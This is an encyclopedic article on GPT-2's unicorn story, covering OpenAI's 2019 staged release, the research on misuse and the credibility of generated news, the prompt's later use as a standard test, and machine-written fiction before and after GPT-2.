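In May 2019, three months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said it would use a staged release, publishing the versions one at a time, from smallest to largest, and studying the effects of each before publishing the next. It also revised its figures for the sizes of the three smaller models during the year.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Size as first stated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million |
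| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

Synced (2019) reported the final step of the model's release on the day it happened, almost nine months after the unicorn story appeared. Anyone with the hardware could now run the model that had written the story.

With the last release, OpenAI announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This statement was based on monitoring by Solaiman and colleagues, who watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers found talk of spam and phishing but no progress toward working tools.

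This search was much more likely to find amateurs than professionals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups are difficult to observe, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The full model also wasn't public during the period they studied. The absence of misuse therefore can't show whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

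OpenAI's partners found firmer evidence that people could steer the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. Each model soon used the vocabulary of its sources and mostly kept to their ideology, although one right-wing model briefly attacked Christianity before returning to its usual targets. OpenAI listed the possibility of such fine-tuning among its findings in November, but still released the full model.

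Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, praised OpenAI in October for explaining its concerns and sharing the model with trusted partners. It also said that future researchers should consider more than deliberate misuse and bias. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on 42 interviews, treats the staged release as one of several trials of new ways to share AI research. Another was OpenAI's decision to offer access to GPT-3, the next model, through a platform.

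### Tests with readers

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. In their earlier work, a person picked the most readable of GPT-2's continuations of a New York Times article. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of respondents judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper. This was better evidence than the unicorn story because it included a comparison with human writing. But the articles, like the unicorn story, were selected by hand, so they didn't show how good GPT-2's typical output was.

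Their follow-up survey used stories that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed advertisements and similar unwanted text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each person a different story. Each respondent rated the story's believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4, and the researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

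| Model | Earlier test: picked stories judged credible | Follow-up: mean score of unpicked stories |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

Three ratings add up to between 3 and 12. The simplest way to rescale that sum to between 1 and 10 is to subtract 2, so a score of 6.91 would correspond to an average rating of just under 3 out of 4. It does not mean that 69% of readers believed the story. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, but the smallest of the three scored significantly lower than both. The full model received 19 perfect scores out of 200, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

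The readers' comments help explain such high scores for unselected text. Many said they could not follow a logical thread through the story, and some suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written it. Solaiman and colleagues note that people often explained inaccuracies away and trusted a story because it seemed plausible. One reader of the full model's output explained their rating with "Specifics and quotes". The unicorn story also gets many of both from Dr. Pérez.

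All the survey's stories came from one prompt, and Kreps and McCain gave no score for a real article on the same scale. Readers can also find a story credible without changing their opinion or vote because of it. Still, the survey measured how ordinary readers judged typical output on a subject someone might want to deceive them about.

OpenAI drew different conclusions from the two rounds of research. In August, the results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November, it was more inclined to release the full model because the gain in credibility over the previous version was small. That comparison is a sensible way to judge one more release, but it leaves out the larger gain, from 6.07 to 6.72, that came with the model OpenAI had already published in August.

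Top-k sampling, the method used for the unicorn story, can make text more convincing to people while leaving a clearer statistical trace for software to detect. Solaiman and colleagues describe a study by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues in which people found top-k text significantly harder to recognise as machine-written than text from nucleus sampling or from the whole vocabulary. But a simple detection program recognised the full model's output with 93% accuracy at k = 40, and with only 74% when the model sampled from the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95%, which the company considered too low to use alone.

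### Clark's view five years later

Jack Clark, who had defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director, reviewed it in 2024 in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. By then he worked at Anthropic, another AI company. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and so far with less effect than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use had probably been one that OpenAI did not foresee, the mass production of low-grade web content for money. He also thought OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled and well-funded as itself, whereas misuse at scale had to wait for tools that anyone could use.

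Clark suspected the delay had even encouraged replication, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also doubted tighter control would have achieved much, because by his rough figures the cost of training such a model had fallen by a factor of 200 in five years.

He still stood by the post's recommendation that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. His main criticism of the original announcement was that OpenAI had named the right misuses but had not done enough experiments to support its warning about each one. For example, it had warned that people could use the model to impersonate others online, but it had not tested this. He made an exception for the research comparing synthetic news articles with real ones.

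## How the text became a landmark

Within a few years, researchers and textbook authors were calling the unicorn story famous. Its prompt became a common test for language models, and literary scholars took an early interest in the story, though it was far from the first machine-written fiction.

### Machine-written fiction before 2019

In 1984 William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter published *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of prose and poems from their program Racter. The cover billed it as the first book ever written by a computer. Racter filled in sentence patterns that people had written, so its grammar was good, but those people deserved much of the credit.

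GPT-2 is a neural network, a kind of program that learns patterns from existing text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy trained small networks to imitate several kinds of writing, and *Creativity in Machine Learning* (2016) reprints some of the results. The imitation Shakespeare has named speakers and old-fashioned vocabulary, but it also has non-words like "srain", and the speeches have little to do with each other. The imitation Wikipedia includes the nonsensical statement that copyright "was the succession of independence in the slop of Syrian influence".

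The artist Ross Goodwin used networks of this type for longer works. A network that he had trained on science fiction screenplays wrote the script for the short film *Sunspring* (2016). In one stage direction, a character is "standing in the stars and sitting on the floor". The director, Oscar Sharp, and the actors had to decide what such lines could mean. For the novel *1 the Road* (2018), Goodwin drove from New York to New Orleans with a camera, a microphone, a GPS receiver and a clock connected to a laptop, and a network turned their data into prose.

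Earlier models had also continued prompts. In 2018 Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin trained a network on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people answer each other's writing prompts. It generated stories from new prompts using top-k sampling, which OpenAI also used a year later.

| Year | Work | Where the program's patterns came from | What held the text together |
|---|---|---|---|
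| 1984 | Racter's book | Templates and rules written by people | The templates |
| 2016 | *Sunspring* | Science fiction screenplays | The director and actors |
| 2018 | *1 the Road* | Literary texts | The route and the clock |
| 2019 | The unicorn story | About 8 million web pages on all subjects | The prompt and the model's use of earlier text |

The story was new in 2019 because GPT-2 kept to one subject and one named scientist for nine paragraphs, starting from two sentences, even though nobody had trained it for fiction or given it templates. Its consistency was poor by human standards, but Karpathy's small networks had rarely produced a consistent sentence.

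### The two sentences as a standard prompt

OpenAI's two-sentence prompt is public, and many researchers know the continuation that OpenAI published. Anyone with a new method can run the same prompt and show readers what has changed.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used the prompt to show that they could steer GPT-2 toward a topic without training it further. For each of 1,641 concepts, they collected sentences with and without the concept and measured how well the two sets could be distinguished by the output of each of the model's 414,720 units, the small components that compute its internal numbers. To steer the model toward a concept, they fixed the units that best distinguished it at the values those units typically have when the concept is present.

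Sixty units, about 0.014% of the total, were enough to steer the 774-million-parameter GPT-2's continuation of the unicorn prompt toward a chosen concept. With the units for "elevator", scientists experience "unusual levitation and deceleration" and fall back to the ground. With the units for "gold", the continuation quotes the chairman of a Canadian gold company. With the units for "retirement", a 45-year-old count misses out on a CIA pension and dies at 75.

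Nothing in the prompt leads to elevators or pensions, so the forced units are the likely cause. But Suau and colleagues present these as successful examples, and they print no unsteered continuation for comparison. The steering also displaced the original subject, since only the continuation for "frustration", one of five, mentions a unicorn again. In another test, they forced 200 units for "bird" after the opening "Once upon a time", and the text broke down into repetitions of "bird".

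Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, gave the prompt to the full GPT-2 to compare ways of choosing the next token. Their own method always takes the highest-scoring token, as greedy decoding does, but first lowers the scores of tokens that occurred among the last 100. This keeps the model out of the loops that greedy decoding produces. A further adjustment makes it less likely to stop early. They printed one short continuation for each of six methods:

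| Method | What the continuation adds |
|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | Dr. John Catt, who had been studying "Andean clouded leopards" |
| Nucleus sampling | A relationship to the "Asian hornless horse" |
| Typical sampling | About 1,200 reported unicorn sightings since the 1860s |
| Eta sampling | A llama herd that is also a species of goat |
| Contrastive search | The name "Urania" and a team from an Argentine university |
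| Penalty decoding | Dr. Carlos Bustamante and "the unicorn language" |

Typical and eta sampling also limit the random draw, while contrastive search selects a likely token that doesn't resemble the earlier text too closely. The last continuation in the table reads smoothly, and Zhu and colleagues consider it coherent, but it attributes the discovery to "an indigenous group" rather than to the scientist in the prompt. None of the six excerpts mentions that the unicorns speak English, the strangest fact in the prompt.

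One continuation per method can illustrate a difference but isn't enough to establish it. *Penalty Decoding* provides better evidence from 50 other prompts, for which two English experts preferred Zhu and colleagues' method to top-k sampling 66% of the time. Even this result is uncertain, because a language model used as the judge in a test with 200 samples chose top-k sampling 56% of the time.

*GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) reports a much weaker result from a small model built for a competition that limits training text to 100 million words, a small fraction of WebText. Given the unicorn prompt and greedy decoding, the model wrote that the unicorns had "a unique way of communicating with each other" and then repeated this until the end. With a penalty on repetition, even this small model followed the conventions of a report on a scientific discovery, citing a study in Nature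 Communications and quoting a Dr. Mark Rosenberg on the unicorn language: "It's not just a myth; it's also a real one."

The prompt also appears in software manuals, including Hugging Face's *GPT-J* documentation, which uses it in sample code for that open model with 6 billion parameters. The sample code corrects "scientist" to "scientists", while the research papers above kept OpenAI's mistake. The code stops after 100 tokens, including the prompt, and the page doesn't show the output, so the two sentences serve only as a familiar way to check that the software runs.

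### Why the prompt is now a worse test

OpenAI presented the prompt as out-of-distribution, and it still is for GPT-2 itself, whose training data predates the story. Suau et al. and Zhu et al. could therefore rerun the prompt without worrying that the model had already seen the story.

The story now appears in research papers, blog posts, news articles and textbooks, so training data drawn from recent web pages probably contains several copies. GPT-2 could recite the Gettysburg Address after training on about 40 copies. A newer model might likewise have memorized parts of the unicorn story, and a good continuation could then come from memory. This is an inference from how training works and how widely the story circulates, not a measured result.

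It is unclear whether language models have memorized the unicorn story, and the evidence from other texts is mixed. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could restore a hidden character's name in short excerpts from fiction. The models could restore names from every film and television script in the test, but from only some of the literary works that were available online. A researcher could run the same test on the unicorn story by hiding "Pérez" or "Ovid" and comparing how often a model restores the name with how often it does so for a similar unpublished text.

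### The story as a specimen

Other researchers have studied the story rather than its prompt. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) cites the four-horned unicorns as evidence that GPT-2 doesn't understand that a unicorn must have exactly one horn. You could correct a person who made this mistake with one sentence, but adding one sentence to GPT-2's training text would barely change the model. It is also unclear how anyone could find and correct the fact among its 1.5 billion parameters.

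The slip alone is weak evidence for this, because top-k sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token. GPT-2 may have given "one-horned" a higher probability than "four-horned", and sampling still picked "four-horned". The paper's experiment with paired questions is more convincing. Two forms of the same question got inconsistent answers 51.6% of the time, which a single unlikely token can't explain.

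Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, tested how well the story follows the structure of real news. One person with experience in journalism labelled the role of each sentence, such as "main event", "previous event" or "evaluation", and another checked the labels. From a collection of 802 labelled articles from the New York Times, Reuters and Xinhua, the researchers set some aside for comparison. They used the rest to estimate how often each role follows each other role, and scored every article by the average logarithm of these probabilities:

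(1/n) × [log p(c₂ | c₁) + log p(c₃ | c₂) + … + log p(cₙ₊₁ | cₙ)]

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the roles of successive sentences, and n is the number of steps between them. The unicorn story scored −2.24, lower than at least 95% of the real articles in the comparison, whose median score was −1.60. If the logarithms are natural, a typical step had a probability of about 11% in the unicorn story and about 20% in the median article.

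The story's sentences read like journalism, but their order is unusual, probably partly because GPT-2 solves the mystery in the second paragraph and reopens it in the eighth. The method is limited because it considers only neighbouring sentences and compares the story mostly with ordinary news, while reports of scientific discoveries may follow a different order.

O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 5. Text Generation* opens with the prompt and the story as "a famous example" of text that is almost indistinguishable from human writing. The qualifier "almost" is needed because the story gives the unicorns a single "distinctive horn" in one sentence and calls them "four-horned" in the next.

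### Raley's talk

Raley gave her talk in November 2019 to a society of scholars who study literature together with science and the arts. She wanted to know how the teaching of reading and writing should change after GPT-2. The talk included two short passages by GPT-2, each labelled as the model's first try.

Her most original point was that GPT-2 is at its best when "generating speech for people who do not exist", such as Dr. Pérez's remark about the blue water. She connected this with work on Grover, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute built to study fake news. By her account, they had found that imitated expert commentary added more to a fake story's credibility than its narrative or data did.

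Raley also argued that GPT-2 belonged to a new era. She contrasted the model with *A Noise Such as a Man Might Make*, a novel by Milton Läufer that combines Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. Läufer's program counted the two-, three- and four-word sequences in the two books and generated new text from the counts, so readers can trace the novel's style to two known sources. GPT-2 represents words as lists of numbers and learned from millions of pages, so readers can't trace its sentences to any particular text.

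Karpathy's and Goodwin's networks represented text as numbers before GPT-2 did, so Raley's case for a break in 2019 is stronger where it rests on the training data. Earlier collections, such as Wikipedia and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, favoured standard English, whereas GPT-2's WebText contained whatever Reddit users had voted for.

She ended with ten proposals for teaching. Students should learn to recognise genres and templates, practise writing in voices other than their own, study a second language, and know what a function does in a programming language. They should also keep writing for themselves, such as in journals and memoirs, and learn to detect disinformation through close reading. The unicorn story would make a good close-reading exercise because it contradicts itself, although the script of her talk never mentions the contradictions.

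### The story as a game

On 5 December 2019 Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released *AI Dungeon 2*, a text adventure game that ran on the full GPT-2. Walton had fine-tuned the model on interactive stories from a website. After each action the player types, the model continues the story. The game had 100,000 players within a week and more than a million by mid-February.

Players could start from any text, and literary scholars soon tried OpenAI's two-sentence prompt. At first, the model introduced an explorer who decided to massacre the unicorns. The scholars tried to continue as the last surviving unicorn, seeking revenge, but the model kept treating their character as human. They went back to the prompt and eventually got a story about an American inventor who makes weapons from unicorn blood.

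Three commands let players control the story. "Revert" removes the latest lines, "alter" changes them, and "remember" stores a fact and adds it to the model's input at every step. When the scholars changed the inventor's pronoun from "his" to "her", the model later wrote that "she has bred the first unicorn calves". When they used "remember" to store that the player was a unicorn, the model wrote more plausibly for a nonhuman character.

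OpenAI chose one finished text out of ten, while a player of *AI Dungeon 2* can reject each passage as it appears. Suppose a story needs nine good paragraphs and each has a 70% chance of being good, independently of the others. Only about 4% of complete samples would then be good (0.7⁹), so a person who picks among finished samples would need about 25 of them on average, or some 220 paragraphs. A player who replaces each bad paragraph immediately would need about 13 paragraphs (9/0.7). The player gets a better story from much less text, but that story is even weaker evidence of what the model can write alone.

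### Machine fiction since GPT-2

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its paper included four poems in the style of Wallace Stevens, labelled uncurated, meaning that nobody had picked the best. In a test with news articles of about 200 words, people distinguished GPT-3's articles from human ones with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A program selected the articles, so the test was much better evidence of typical quality than one sample chosen from ten.

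In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a short story that an unreleased model had written from a prompt for a "metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". The narrator is an AI that invents a grieving woman named Mila and comments on inventing her as it goes. Altman wrote that this was the first time AI writing had really struck him. Like the unicorn story, it was a single text that the company had chosen, but Altman did not say how many tries it took.

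A study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, published in October 2025, is more informative because it compared machine and human writing directly. Three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers trained in graduate writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were machine-written.

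When the AI systems worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the humans. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87. The passages were only slightly longer than the unicorn story, so the result doesn't show that a model could sustain the same quality through a novel.

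Meanwhile, training a model like GPT-2 became cheap. In July 2024 Karpathy trained a full-size version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 24 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It cost $672, about one sixty-fourth of the $43,000 he estimated for the original. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, cost him about $20. His $73 model of January 2026 was meant to match GPT-2's test score, not its size. All these prices cover only computing time, not collecting the data or writing the software.
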